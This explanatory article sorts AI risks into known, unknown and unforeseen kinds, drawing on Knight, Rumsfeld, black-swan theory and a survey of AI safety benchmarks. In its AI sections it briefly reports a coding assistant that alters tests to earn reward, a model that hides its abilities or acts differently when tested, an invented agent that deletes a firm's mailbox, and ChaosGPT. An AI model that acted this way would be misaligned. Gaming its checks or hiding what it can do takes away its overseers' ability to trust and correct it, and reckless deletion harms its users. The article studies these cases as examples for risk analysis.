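# Known, unknown and unforeseen risks from AI, and the limits of validating AI behaviour

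## What it means for a risk to be known, unknown or unforeseen

Risk assessment means finding out, before people rely on something, what harm it could do, how often and how badly. Engineers, economists and military planners have each found it useful to sort dangers by how much is known about them. A known risk is one that somebody has described, with evidence of how often it happens and how bad it gets, such as house fires for an insurer. An unknown risk has also been described, but nobody has established what triggers it, how often it happens or how bad it gets. An unforeseen risk is one that the people responsible had not described before it happened. Risk assessment has become more urgent with artificial intelligence because developers release systems whose behaviour they cannot fully list in advance.

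### Hazards, risks and AI agents

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a frayed cable or a program that can delete files. A risk is the possible harm itself, together with how likely it is, how severe it would be and how uncertain both estimates are. The same frayed cable poses a much larger risk in a paper warehouse than in an empty concrete yard.

Definitions of risk and related terms vary. The OECD report *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI hazard" for a potential danger and "AI incident" for harm that has actually happened. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that this definition fits only events somebody has already thought of, where the doubt is about whether they will occur or what effects they will have. *The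 Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) objects that the ISO standard counts welcome surprises as risks and looks mainly at risk to an organisation, although AI can also endanger people outside it. The white paper's point matters more for sorting risks by how much is known about them, because a firm can follow the ISO definition and still have no obvious place to record that its list of events may be incomplete.

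An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers train a large language model to predict text, then train it further to answer questions and act on requests. An agent is a language model with tools (such as an email account, a web browser or a file system) and some form of memory, so it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes agents as "systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act. When a chatbot gives bad advice about deleting files, a person still has to follow it, but an agent can delete the files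 itself, leaving people less chance to intervene.

Engineers check a system in two ways before they trust it. Verification checks that it meets its written specification. Validation checks that it does what people actually need, safely, in the conditions where they will use it. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm phrased verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", questions repeated in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. NASA's systems engineering handbook likewise ties verification to a product's requirements, and SEBoK's *System Verification*, from a reference work for systems engineers, ties validation to working on the right problem.

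A system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the specification for an office assistant requires it to delete only the messages its user has told it to delete. A user types "clear my inbox", meaning "answer what needs answering", and the assistant deletes everything. On a literal reading, it did what the specification required, because whoever wrote the specification had not thought of that phrase. Verification can catch only the hazards that somebody thought to write down. Validation has to catch the rest, and it depends on having a fair idea of how people will use the system.

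### Two questions and four cells

The usual grid sorts risks by whether the assessor is aware of them and whether they are understood, meaning that there is evidence about their triggers, frequency and severity. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four combinations as an "awareness-understanding matrix", and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies the same grid to AI safety tests.

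| | Aware of the risk | Not aware of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Understood** | Known known: a *known* risk | Unknown known: an *unforeseen* risk that others had described |
| **Not understood** | Known unknown: an *unknown* risk | Unknown unknown: an *unforeseen* risk that nobody had described |

An unknown known is a risk that some people understand while others are unaware of it, or that an organisation understands at one time and is unaware of at another, so the term is not a contradiction. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of edge cases that theory covers and current tests miss. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* refers to risks that other fields have documented and AI testers overlook, and the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* mentions knowledge that people have forgotten or ignored.

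An unknown known and an unknown unknown are equally surprising to the person in charge, but reading more widely or asking someone in another department can turn up only the first, because nobody yet knows about the second. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend reviewing assumptions and watching the system in use to catch unknown knowns. For unknown unknowns, they suggest open-ended exploration of ways the system could fail, plus a margin in the final risk estimate for whatever the exploration misses. Known unknowns call for scenarios and projections, and known knowns for plain measurement.

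Not everyone fills the cells the same way, which causes confusion. *Characterizing unknown unknowns* (Kim, 2012), a conference paper for project managers, starts from a version that sorts events by whether their occurrence is known and whether their impact is known. Kim objects that this version would class a rare but famous kind of event as an unknown unknown merely because nobody can say if or when it will happen. Kim's own grid replaces "occurrence" with "identification" (whether anyone has named the event) and keeps certainty as the other axis. It classes hurricanes as known unknowns, because people know what they are but not where the next one will land. On the awareness-understanding matrix, hurricane risk with a long statistical record is closer to a known known, because a risk can be well understood even if individual cases can't be predicted.

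How much evidence is enough for understanding is a matter of judgement. In *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde count a belief as knowledge if it is approximately true and reasonably well justified for the purpose at hand. A watch that runs three minutes slow gives its wearer knowledge of the time on most days, but not when the wearer needs to know how long is left to escape a time bomb. By the same reasoning, an estimate of the failure rate that counts as knowledge for a spelling checker may not count as knowledge for a system that moves money.

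### Rumsfeld's phrase and Knight's distinction

The popular names for the cells go back to a Pentagon press briefing on 12 February 2002. A reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, given reports that there was no evidence of a direct link. According to the transcript, CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), Rumsfeld replied that reports that something hasn't happened always interest him. He said that besides known knowns and known unknowns there are unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", and that these have tended to be the difficult ones. When a reporter asked whether the Iraqi link was an unknown unknown, Rumsfeld declined to say. Another reporter objected that the question had been whether he knew of any evidence, not about anything unknowable.

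The protest was fair. Every subject may contain gaps that nobody has noticed, so their possible existence cannot support one particular claim about Iraq. The phrase is useful against a narrower mistake, which is to treat a lack of information about an activity as a sign that the activity is not going on. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld recalls hearing a version of the phrase from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when the two sat on a commission on missile threats in the late 1990s. Some intelligence briefers had made this mistake, and several countries' missiles turned out to be more advanced than expected. Faulkner and colleagues trace the distinction further back, to engineers in the 1950s. Rumsfeld named only three categories; according to Kim, people began using the full four-part grid after his remarks.

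The economist Frank Knight had made a related distinction eighty years earlier, while trying to explain why businesses make profits. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. People can measure it when they can place a case in a group of similar cases and work out, by calculation or from past records, how outcomes are spread across the group. Suppose an insurer covers 50,000 houses, and its records show two fires a year for every thousand. It can expect about 100 fires a year, set its premiums to match and treat the total as an ordinary cost. Someone deciding whether the public will want a new invention has no such group, because the situation is nearly unique. Knight concluded that measurable risk is "not in effect an uncertainty at all", and that profit comes from bearing the unmeasurable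 kind.

He added, however, that whether the odds are measurable makes no practical difference to a person who faces only one case, since a householder either has a fire or does not. Statistics that reassure a developer with a million customers may therefore be of little use to any one customer.

Knight's distinction matches the line between known and unknown risks fairly well. It helps little with unforeseen risks, because Knight wrote mostly about people weighing possibilities they had already thought of, though he briefly mentions occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. Unlike nearly everyone else, including modern risk assessors, Knight does not call a danger a risk if nobody has measured it.

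### Known to whom, and when

Rumsfeld describes the attacks of 11 September 2001 as perhaps the most horrific unknown unknown that America has experienced. But the nineteen hijackers knew the plan and the people responsible for stopping it did not, so by the definitions in the table it was an unknown known. The labels describe what a particular person or group knows at a particular time, rather than properties of the event.

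A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, numbered 0 to 36, and an American wheel has one more, marked 00. Faulkner and colleagues imagine a player who has only ever heard of the European game and sits down at an American table. This player knows that the next number is uncertain, and could even work out odds, but doesn't consider 00 as a possibility. A second player has heard of both wheels but wrongly believes this one is European, and so rules 00 out. The players' beliefs don't change the chance of the ball landing on 00. Both know that they don't know the next number, but both have left out a possible result. An outcome can therefore be unforeseen even when everybody was already asking the question it answers.

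Organisations spread knowledge across people in much the same way. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, follows a single risk through a company. An executive accepts the risk based on a summary. An operator later encounters it as a confusing state on a screen, a developer has to repair it while only partly understanding the cause, and an auditor tries to work out whether the running system posed the same risk the executive accepted. The same can happen across institutions. A regulator may approve a product without foreseeing a flaw that a researcher has measured many times. A statement that a risk "was known" is therefore incomplete unless it includes who knew and when.

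### Unforeseen is not the same as unforeseeable

A risk is unforeseen if the people responsible had not described it beforehand. Calling it unforeseeable is a much stronger claim, because it means that nobody could have described it with the information that existed at the time. The two are easy to confuse after an accident, and those in charge have an obvious reason to prefer "unforeseeable".

Kim gives three reasons why a risk goes unidentified. The knowledge may be unavailable because it does not exist yet, it may exist where the people who need it cannot get at it, or somebody may have noticed the risk and neglected it. Only unavailable knowledge makes a risk truly unforeseeable, and Kim finds no such case among three famous disasters. Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, people had identified the danger and neglected it, though they had not identified the combined effect of the storm, the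 failing flood defences and the design of the levees. Managers at the Deepwater Horizon oil well in 2010 were hurrying to finish despite several signs of trouble. People had also ignored warnings before the Fukushima disaster in 2011. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Reducing Unwelcome Surprises in Project Management* similarly describes many supposed unknown unknowns in business projects as "things no one has bothered to find out".

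Kim's argument relies on hindsight. Investigators examined all three cases after the event, when they knew which warnings to look for. A warning that stands out in an inquiry may have been one of hundreds at the time. The cases show that the information existed, but not how hard it would have been to pick out.

### An invented example: the emptied mailbox

In a hypothetical case, a small accountancy firm installs an AI agent to read, file and answer its email. The owner tells it to "clear my inbox", and it deletes the entire mailbox. Overnight, the firm's backup service, which copies every change, deletes its own copy too, and the firm loses eleven years of correspondence.

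Some weeks earlier, a security researcher had given the agent that same instruction 200 times in test mailboxes. It deleted everything in six of the runs, and the researcher posted the result on a specialist forum. The developer had not seen the post. Its own list of hazards included "may delete mail the user wants to keep", but the likelihood column was blank. The owner thought of the agent as something that drafts replies and had never considered deletion. Nobody had thought about the agent and the backup service together, and the researcher's test mailboxes had no backup.

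| | Mailbox deleted: before | Mailbox deleted: after | Backup lost too: before | Backup lost too: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Researcher** | Known known | Known known | Unknown unknown | Known unknown |
| **Developer** | Known unknown | Known known | Unknown unknown | Known unknown |
| **Owner** | Unknown known | Known unknown | Unknown unknown | Known unknown |

The developer comes to understand the deletion better only because it finds the forum post after the accident and repeats the tests. The owner has seen one case and doesn't know how common it is, so the deletion remains a known unknown to the owner until the developer shares its figures. The loss of the backup becomes a known unknown to all three, because one accident is enough to describe the risk but far too little to measure it. The researcher knew the most but still underestimated the harm, because the researcher had measured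 how often the agent emptied a mailbox but had not asked what else might be copying that mailbox.

Nobody foresaw the loss of the backup, but it was foreseeable. The backup service's manual said that it copied deletions, and the agent's documentation said that it could delete, so anyone who read both could have worked out that the backup might be lost. It is harder to say whether anyone should have, because an office that runs 50 programs has 1,225 pairs to consider, as well as every group of three.

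## Black swans and other ways of classifying surprise

The grid of known and unknown risks does not record how bad an event would be or how it would arise, and it has no obvious place for a danger that somebody considered and dismissed. Several other schemes cover these points. For example, car engineers use the ISO 21448 standard to sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The most famous label is "black swan", which different writers apply to different events.

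### Extreme events that nobody expected

Europeans assumed that all swans were white until they found black ones in Australia. Nassim Taleb, a writer and former financial trader, named a kind of event after them. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan* (2007), he gives a Black Swan three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact. Afterwards, people think up explanations that make it look predictable. His examples include the First World War, the collapse of the Soviet bloc, the spread of the internet and the stock market crash of 1987. The impact can be good or bad, and the failure of something everybody expected to happen can also be a Black Swan. Like the labels in the grid, the term is relative to the observer, and Taleb calls the search for an "objective"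 Black Swan the worst mistake his readers make.

Taleb advises worrying less about improving forecasts and more about surviving their errors. A firm that cannot predict a market crash can still keep its debts small enough to survive one. He also warns against drawing too specific a lesson from the last surprise. After the First World War, the French built fortifications along the route of the previous German invasion, and in the next war Hitler went around them.

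People who take precautions of this kind get little thanks. Taleb imagines a legislator who forces airlines to fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors just before the September 2001 attacks would have taken place. The doors prevent them, so nobody learns what the doors prevented, and the public resents the expense. Anyone who has to justify money spent guarding against rare events faces the same difficulty.

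The three attributes are awkward for sorting risks. Nobody can check how people will explain an event until it has happened, so that attribute doesn't help sort future dangers. Taleb also applies the first attribute loosely. He counts the 1987 stock market crash as a black swan, although earlier crashes, most famously the one in 1929, pointed to the possibility. He even remarks that nearly everything significant might qualify.

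### Events that somebody had ruled out

Terje Aven, a professor of risk analysis at the University of Stavanger in Norway, counts any extreme event as a black swan if it is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs (*Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, 2015). The event may be an unknown unknown, an unknown known, or something people had thought of but judged so improbable that they did not believe it would occur.

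The last of these is new. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), an industry report to which Aven was a key contributor, explains it using the example of a man called John who drinks every day from a container of water. One day the container holds poison. If John had never considered this possibility, it was an unknown known, because other people know that such things happen. If an analyst had instead considered that poison and ruled it out with a physical argument that failed because real conditions differed from the assumed ones, the analyst would have classified the poison as a known risk with a probability close to zero, although it was known only in the analyst's opinion.

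Evidence can support such opinions. According to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, engineers accepted until about 1960 that natural gas could not explode in the open air, and experiments supported this view. But those experiments had used too little gas, and later trials with larger quantities showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open. Analysts had also dropped the tsunami that damaged the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 from their lists because they considered it too unlikely.

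Whether a probability is negligible also depends on how many chances the event has to occur. The report gives the example of an event with a 1 in 10,000 probability on one offshore installation. Across 100 installations, the probability that it happens on at least one is about 1 in 100, so nobody should be surprised if it does.

Aven treats the three types separately because they need different measures. Unknown knowns call for wider reading and asking around, as on the grid. Events that people have dismissed call for rechecking the assumptions and recording, beside each probability, how strong the evidence for it is. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association illustrates this by comparing an ordinary coin with one that nobody is allowed to inspect. Most people would put the chance of heads at 50 per cent for both, but only the figure for the ordinary coin has much evidence behind it. Unknown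 unknowns call for resilience, the ability to absorb disturbances that nobody had in mind. A lecturer who copes well with unexpected questions is resilient, although past performance gives only a rough idea of how the next lecture will go.

Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, argue that the term should cover only unknown unknowns, because the wider use is misleading and counterproductive in risk management. Under the wider definition, an operator who skipped an analysis, or did it badly, could describe the resulting accident with the same phrase as an event that no scientist could have imagined. Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"*, had already complained that people in industry and government use such images as excuses to wait for an accident before doing anything.

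The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association kept the wider definition two years after this objection, but it did not treat the label as an excuse. It describes unforeseen incidents as largely a sign of "our failure to see what is coming, even when we ought to". It also considers unknown unknowns less likely in an industry with strong knowledge and long experience. Under the narrow definition, an oil company would therefore have few black swans to look for and would need another name for its most common surprises. Haugen and Vinnem are right that "it was a black swan" alone gives too little information for an inquiry, so people should be required to say which type they mean, whichever definition is used.

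Some accidents do not fit neatly into one type. A blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well, is on every driller's list of hazards. At Deepwater Horizon in 2010, people misjudged the results of pressure tests and missed data showing that fluid was entering the well. The equipment then failed to divert the gas, and the cutting valve failed to seal the well. The report observes that risk analyses tend not to detect such combinations of failures, and that analysts who do spot one would normally ignore it as too improbable. A combination can therefore be a surprise either because nobody listed it or because analysts multiplied several small probabilities and dismissed the result.

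A "perfect storm" differs from a dismissed event in that people understand its parts and have good statistics on them. Builders of offshore platforms can work out how often waves of a given height occur, design for very high ones and accept a small chance of a higher one. Paté-Cornell explains the difference by distinguishing epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. Research can reduce the first but not the second. Taleb's "grey swan" is an extreme event that people can model, according to GARP's *Swans rhinos and elephants are animating risk debates*. Glette-Iversen and Aven (2021), in *On the meaning of and relationship between dragon-kings, black swans*, found that the relationship between these concepts remained unclear despite considerable research.

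### Misjudging a world that has not changed

*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues that black swans can occur in an unchanging environment because people may be wrong about how likely an event is and how bad it would be. In an example from Faulkner and colleagues, a gambler believes that 12 cannot come up because it has come up on the last three spins. The gambler is wrong even though the wheel has not changed. By contrast, AI researchers often assume that black swans come from a changing environment, such as a market that stops behaving as it did when a trading program learned from it.

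Lee and colleagues state the idea using a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of choices made step by step. At each step a person in some state *s* takes an action *a*, receives a reward *R* (negative for a loss) and moves to another state with some probability. The rewards and probabilities stay the same over time. Two functions describe the person's mistakes. The function *u* turns the real reward into the perceived one, and *w* does the same for probabilities. A combination of state and action is a black swan if it meets two conditions:

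- **High risk:** *R* − *u*(*R*) < −*C*. The real loss is worse than the perceived loss by more than a large amount *C*.
- **Rare:** *w*(*P*₁ + … + *P*ᵢ) = *w*(*P*₁ + … + *P*ᵢ₋₁), although 0 < *P*ᵢ < *ε*. The combination really occurs with a small probability *P*ᵢ, below a limit *ε*, but the person perceives it as impossible.

The sums in the second condition start with the least probable combination and add the others in order of increasing probability. If adding a combination leaves the perceived total unchanged, the person has assigned that combination zero probability.

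Suppose a householder has a 1 per cent chance each year of a flood that costs 1,000, but believes that a flood cannot happen and would cost only 200 if it did. Let *C* be 500 and *ε* be 2 per cent. The difference between real and perceived loss is −1,000 − (−200) = −800, which is below −500, so the flood is high risk. It is also rare, because its real probability of 0.01 lies between 0 and 0.02. If it is the least probable event, then *w*(0.01) = *w*(0) = 0, and both conditions hold. Insurance at 5 a year looks like a waste to this householder, although floods cost 10 a year on average. Even if the river stays the same, the chance of at least one flood over a century is about 63 per cent.

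A neighbour may know how much a flood would really cost and still believe that one is impossible. The neighbour's perceived loss equals the real loss, so the flood is not a black swan under this definition. It would be one under Aven's, and it would be just as big a shock.

Lee and colleagues use the formal model to show that, as people gain experience, their estimates converge on the distorted picture instead of the real one. If people keep misreading data in the same way, more of it won't eliminate their error, and the error that remains grows with the distortion. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend correcting perception, and doing so more often where the distortion is larger or the neglected events are more frequent.

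The evidence that people make this mistake is mixed. Lee and colleagues illustrate distorted judgement with an insurance policy that costs 15 and covers a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000. They write that most people would buy it, even though the average loss is only 10. But those buyers give a rare loss too much weight, while the definition requires people to give it none. The paper's main historical case is the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. Lee and colleagues argue that only investors' perception of the bank changed over the final 72 hours, while an official estimate of its capacity to bear losses stayed at 11.7 per cent. But a bank depends on its lenders' confidence, so its circumstances change when lenders' beliefs do.

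The model also adds any state a person never imagined to that person's list with a probability of zero, so it treats unimagined events the same as those the person ruled out. This simplifies the mathematics, but the two mistakes have different remedies. In the earlier roulette example, the player who wrongly ruled out 00 can check the wheel, but the player who had never heard of 00 has no reason to look.

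### Where the hazard comes from

To know that people were surprised doesn't tell an engineer where to look for the next surprise. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda for machine learning, therefore put three other kinds of hazard beside the familiar known and unknown unknowns:

- **Emergence:** a hazard that appears as a system grows or as its parts combine, and that does not exist in smaller versions or in the separate parts.
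- **Long tails:** unusual or extreme events, each of them rare, from a distribution that contains a great many rare cases or a few enormous ones.
- **Adversaries and deception:** a person, system or force that sets out to attack, subvert or deceive.

These categories overlap because they describe different things about a hazard. Known and unknown unknowns concern what people know about it, emergence concerns how it arises, long tails concern how unusual it is, and adversaries concern whether someone intends harm. One hazard can fit all of them, so the list is more useful for prompting people to think of hazards than for sorting them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a newly emerged hazard starts as an unknown unknown and can become a known unknown once somebody detects it, and that an attacker can cause a long-tail event. They do not claim that the list is complete, and they mention feedback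 loops as a possible addition.

The extra entries are useful because they suggest different work. A self-driving car has to recognise stop signs that are tilted or partly hidden and ignore others, such as one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Engineers know about stop signs but can't list every way a car might encounter one. For this kind of hazard, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend testing and training systems on strange events, including simulated ones.

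Attackers need a different response because they have a reason to try whatever nobody has seen before, which makes past frequencies a poor guide to their next move. Taleb similarly argues that knowing New York is an easy target for terrorists may be worth nothing once the enemy knows that you know. Fraudsters try something else when a defence succeeds, whereas people don't change their shirts because a car has learned to ignore the signs printed on them.

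Hendrycks and colleagues also judge which areas of research help with which hazards. They think detecting anomalies (inputs or behaviour unlike anything seen before) helps with all five, while teaching systems to represent human values helps only with known unknowns. They call this a snapshot, and it is based on their opinion, not on measurements. If they are right, a developer who has worked hard on one kind of hazard may have done little about another.

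### Why rare, large harms get little legal attention

Kolt (2023) argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that researchers may describe large-scale harms from AI at length without lawmakers doing anything about them. For example, AI farming systems could cause widespread crop failures. Drug-discovery software could help someone design chemical weapons, and in one experiment such a program generated designs for the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons in less than six hours. Chatbots used by millions of people could shift a society's values or the outcome of its elections.

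Kolt does not expect the market to deal with such harms, because a company that builds an AI system does not pay for damage spread thinly across a whole society, and competition rewards whoever releases first. Legislators also have reasons to neglect these harms. A catastrophe may fall between the responsibilities of several agencies, elections reward politicians who focus on nearer problems, and conventional risk analysis gives little weight to harms that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. As a result, Kolt argues, the European Union's AI Act and the White House's AI Bill of Rights dealt mainly with immediate risks. Kolt proposes "algorithmic preparedness", based on five principles: anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and a recalibrated approach to risk.

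The article predates the final AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act includes duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", so the criticism applies less to it than to the proposal. Kolt's explanation of the incentives does not depend on either version.

Kolt uses "black swan" broadly, giving the 2008 recession, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as examples, but notes that Taleb objects to calling the pandemic one. The AI scenarios are also events that people have already described, so they are unknown risks rather than unforeseen ones, and Haugen and Vinnem would presumably not call them black swans. This helps Kolt's case, because a legislature can hardly write a specific rule about something nobody has thought of, but it can require a company to investigate a described harm whose likelihood is unknown.

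### The 1987 crash under each scheme

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' share prices, fell by 22.6 per cent. Taleb explicitly classifies the crash, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. The other entries follow from the definitions.

| Scheme | Sorts by | The 1987 crash |
|---|---|---|
| Taleb | Expectation, impact and later explanation | A Black Swan |
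| Aven | What a given person knew or believed | A black swan for investors who had thought of such a fall and dismissed it |
| Haugen and Vinnem | Whether anybody knew of the possibility | Not a black swan, because markets had crashed before |
| Lee and colleagues | Gap between real and perceived loss and probability | A black swan only for investors who thought it impossible and also underestimated the loss |
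| Hendrycks and colleagues | Knowledge, origin, rarity and intent | A long-tail event, a known unknown to a few people and an unknown unknown to most |
| Kolt | Unpredictability and harm to society | A black swan, and an algorithmic one only so far as automated trading caused it |

Some of this is disagreement about words. Hendrycks and colleagues call the crash an unknown unknown to most people, but if a few people saw it coming, it was an unknown known to the rest under the earlier grid. An investor would take the same precautions under either name. It also matters little in advance whether people will later find the event easy to explain.

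It matters whether investors had failed to imagine the crash or had dismissed it. Share prices typically move by about 1 per cent a day, so in a model that uses the bell curve, a fall of 22.6 per cent is more than 20 standard deviations from the average and should practically never happen. Investors will keep larger reserves after the crash in either case. If they decide that it was unimaginable, they may go on using the same model, but if they decide that the model had wrongly ruled it out, they will also replace the model and every other estimate that came from it.

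## Where language models and agents fall in these classifications

A single AI system can pose risks from all four cells of the grid. Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer customers' questions. The model will sometimes state falsehoods, and its developer has measured how often. The next update may give it new abilities, and nobody can yet predict which. Researchers may have published a weakness in the model that nobody at the bank has read about. The model may also fail in a way that nobody has thought of. Whether an AI risk is known or unknown therefore depends on the system, the harm and the person asking.

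### The matrix applied to AI

Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate the cells of their awareness-understanding matrix with examples from AI. Their known known is a system that exploits its reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour during training, in an unintended but predictable way. For example, a programming assistant that earns points whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to alter the tests, and researchers can reproduce this by repeating the training. Their known unknown is a sudden advance in ability. Developers have reason to expect new abilities because of scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the data and computing power used to train it. But they can't use these laws to predict exactly which abilities will appear or what will follow. Their unknown unknown is a failure that several factors cause together and that no existing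 data points to.

A known known may become a known unknown again when an AI system changes. Engineers can estimate how often a power grid will fail by diagramming its generators, lines and transformers and combining the failure rates of the parts. A neural network, the kind of program behind a language model, does not divide into parts with their own failure rates, and developers keep changing it. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs. If a developer measures how often an assistant deletes the wrong file and then trains it further, the measured rate applies to the old version, and the new version's rate is unknown.

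The classification also depends on whether the assessor is looking at the system itself, its use or its effects on society. Wisakanto and colleagues expect mostly known knowns in a system's technical workings, where engineers can run experiments. They expect many known unknowns in how people use the system, and some risks in society at large that nobody has yet recognised or understood.

This ordering is slightly too simple. The same paper lists strategic deception, in which a system learns to hide its abilities or intentions, among the hazards that come from a system's internal workings, and describes those workings as hard to interpret. A laboratory can run a model a million times, but the runs are weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use if it behaves differently whenever it detects a test.

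### What 210 safety benchmarks test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* assigns each of 210 AI safety benchmarks to a cell of the grid.

| Cell | Benchmarks | Share | What they typically do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | 81% | Test for a predefined harm with fixed prompts, such as standard attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules |
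| Known unknowns | 33 | 16% | Search for new ways to trigger a harm that people already understand |
| Unknown knowns | 5 | 2% | Test for problems that other researchers have documented and safety testers tend to overlook |
| Unknown unknowns | 2 | 1% | Look for behaviour that nobody specified in advance |

The coding rule considers whether people are aware of the risk, and whether they have empirical knowledge of it or have verified ways the system fails. A benchmark counts as testing a known known if it specifies both the type of harm and the trigger beforehand. For example, a test might swap the names of ethnic groups in otherwise identical questions to see whether the answers change. Programs that keep rewriting a prompt until the model misbehaves count as testing known unknowns, because nobody chose the successful prompt in advance.

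The rule's obvious weakness is that nobody can design a benchmark for a hazard they have never thought of. Applied strictly, the rule would leave the last two rows empty. The five benchmarks for unknown knowns cover problems such as inputs that differ from a model's training data. Their creators knew about these problems, so "unknown" here means unknown to the rest of the field.

The last row includes two benchmarks because of how they search for behaviour. In one, researchers had language models write the test questions and looked at what turned up. In the other, several models interact with one another. Methods like these have revealed behaviour such as larger models doing worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and herd behaviour in groups of agents. These behaviours stopped being unknown unknowns once researchers reported them.

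The counts are therefore better evidence of how people test than of where the dangers are. Many of the 170 benchmarks may cover the same few harms, since one popular subject can attract dozens of them. The imbalance still matters, because about four in five of the tests are poorly suited to finding anything their creators had not already thought of. Only 72 of the 210 state which risks they leave out, so a developer who sees a good score may not learn what was left untested.

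Many of the 170 also fit the label "known known" only loosely. A risk is known only if there is evidence of both its frequency and its severity, but 166 of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of tests a model passes. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those include a principled reason for their levels.

A pass rate doesn't give the frequency in use either, because people make some requests far more often than others. The review suggests a simple correction:

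calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

The review applies its formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. In tests, the model refused 97.8 per cent of harmful requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of those about sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, 0.05 per cent of requests concerned self-harm and 5.93 per cent concerned sexual content. The formula gives about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and about 9,000 per million for sexual content. (The review prints about 1,200 per million for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.) The rate of unrefused requests was about seven times as high for sexual content as for self-harm in the tests, but it is about 800 times as high once the formula accounts for how common each kind of request is.

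Even the corrected figure is accurate only if users phrase their requests as the testers did, and it doesn't measure severity. Eleven bad answers about self-harm could do more damage than thousands about sex. Many of the risks in the top row are therefore still known unknowns, even though researchers have precise test scores for them.

### A catalogue of risks that people have described

A hazard may be documented even though nobody has built a test for it. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe a database of documented hazards in *The AI risk repository*. They searched and asked experts for documents that classify risks from AI, found 74, and extracted 1,725 entries from them. They sort the entries by cause (human or AI, intentional or unintentional, before or after release) and by type of harm, using seven domains divided into 24 subdomains.

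There are far fewer than 1,725 separate dangers, because the frameworks overlap and often use different names for the same thing. Only 7 per cent of the frameworks cover risks from several AI systems interacting. An organisation that used one of the others as its checklist could easily have missed those risks, which would then have been unknown knowns for it.

The repository is useful for judging whether an accident was a surprise because it has a cutoff date. Slattery and colleagues stopped adding documents in December 2025, so anything in it was on record before 2026. But a listing doesn't show how often a harm happens, and the subdomains are very broad. One covers AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, which could describe a program that cheats at a game or one that seizes power. Almost any accident will therefore count as "described", even though a safety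 manager who had read only the subdomain's name would not know what to do.

### Whether incalculable harms are risks

In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) objects to calling everything that might go wrong with AI a risk. Regulators conventionally calculate risk by multiplying a harm's probability by its impact. This works if they can list the possible outcomes and know how likely each one is. Fry argues that with some new AI systems, nobody knows what the harms will be, who will suffer them or how likely they are, so regulators cannot make the calculation. Fry calls these harms "unknown unknowns". Knight likewise reserved the word "risk" for what people can measure.

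One of Fry's illustrations is ChaosGPT, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A developer created it about a month after GPT-4's release and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted messages on Twitter, but failed. A developer who can write a catastrophe into an instruction has already described it, so it is a known unknown on the grid. Fry's argument is stronger for effects that nobody has described.

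Fry also writes that many harms from AI are already known and that they fall disproportionately on marginalised groups. Speech recognition works badly for people who speak in ways its developers did not allow for, and some of them change how they talk to use it. An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned a disproportionate number of pictures of black women. If a company or regulator classifies these harms as unknown, it gains a reason to wait for more research. Paté-Cornell complained that people use the idea of black swans in much the same way.

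These claims do not contradict each other, because they are about different harms, and neither applies to AI as a whole. Someone who thinks mainly of future systems may conclude that regulators have nothing solid to work with, although people are already complaining about present ones. Focusing on documented harms may instead lead someone to assume that the list is nearly complete.

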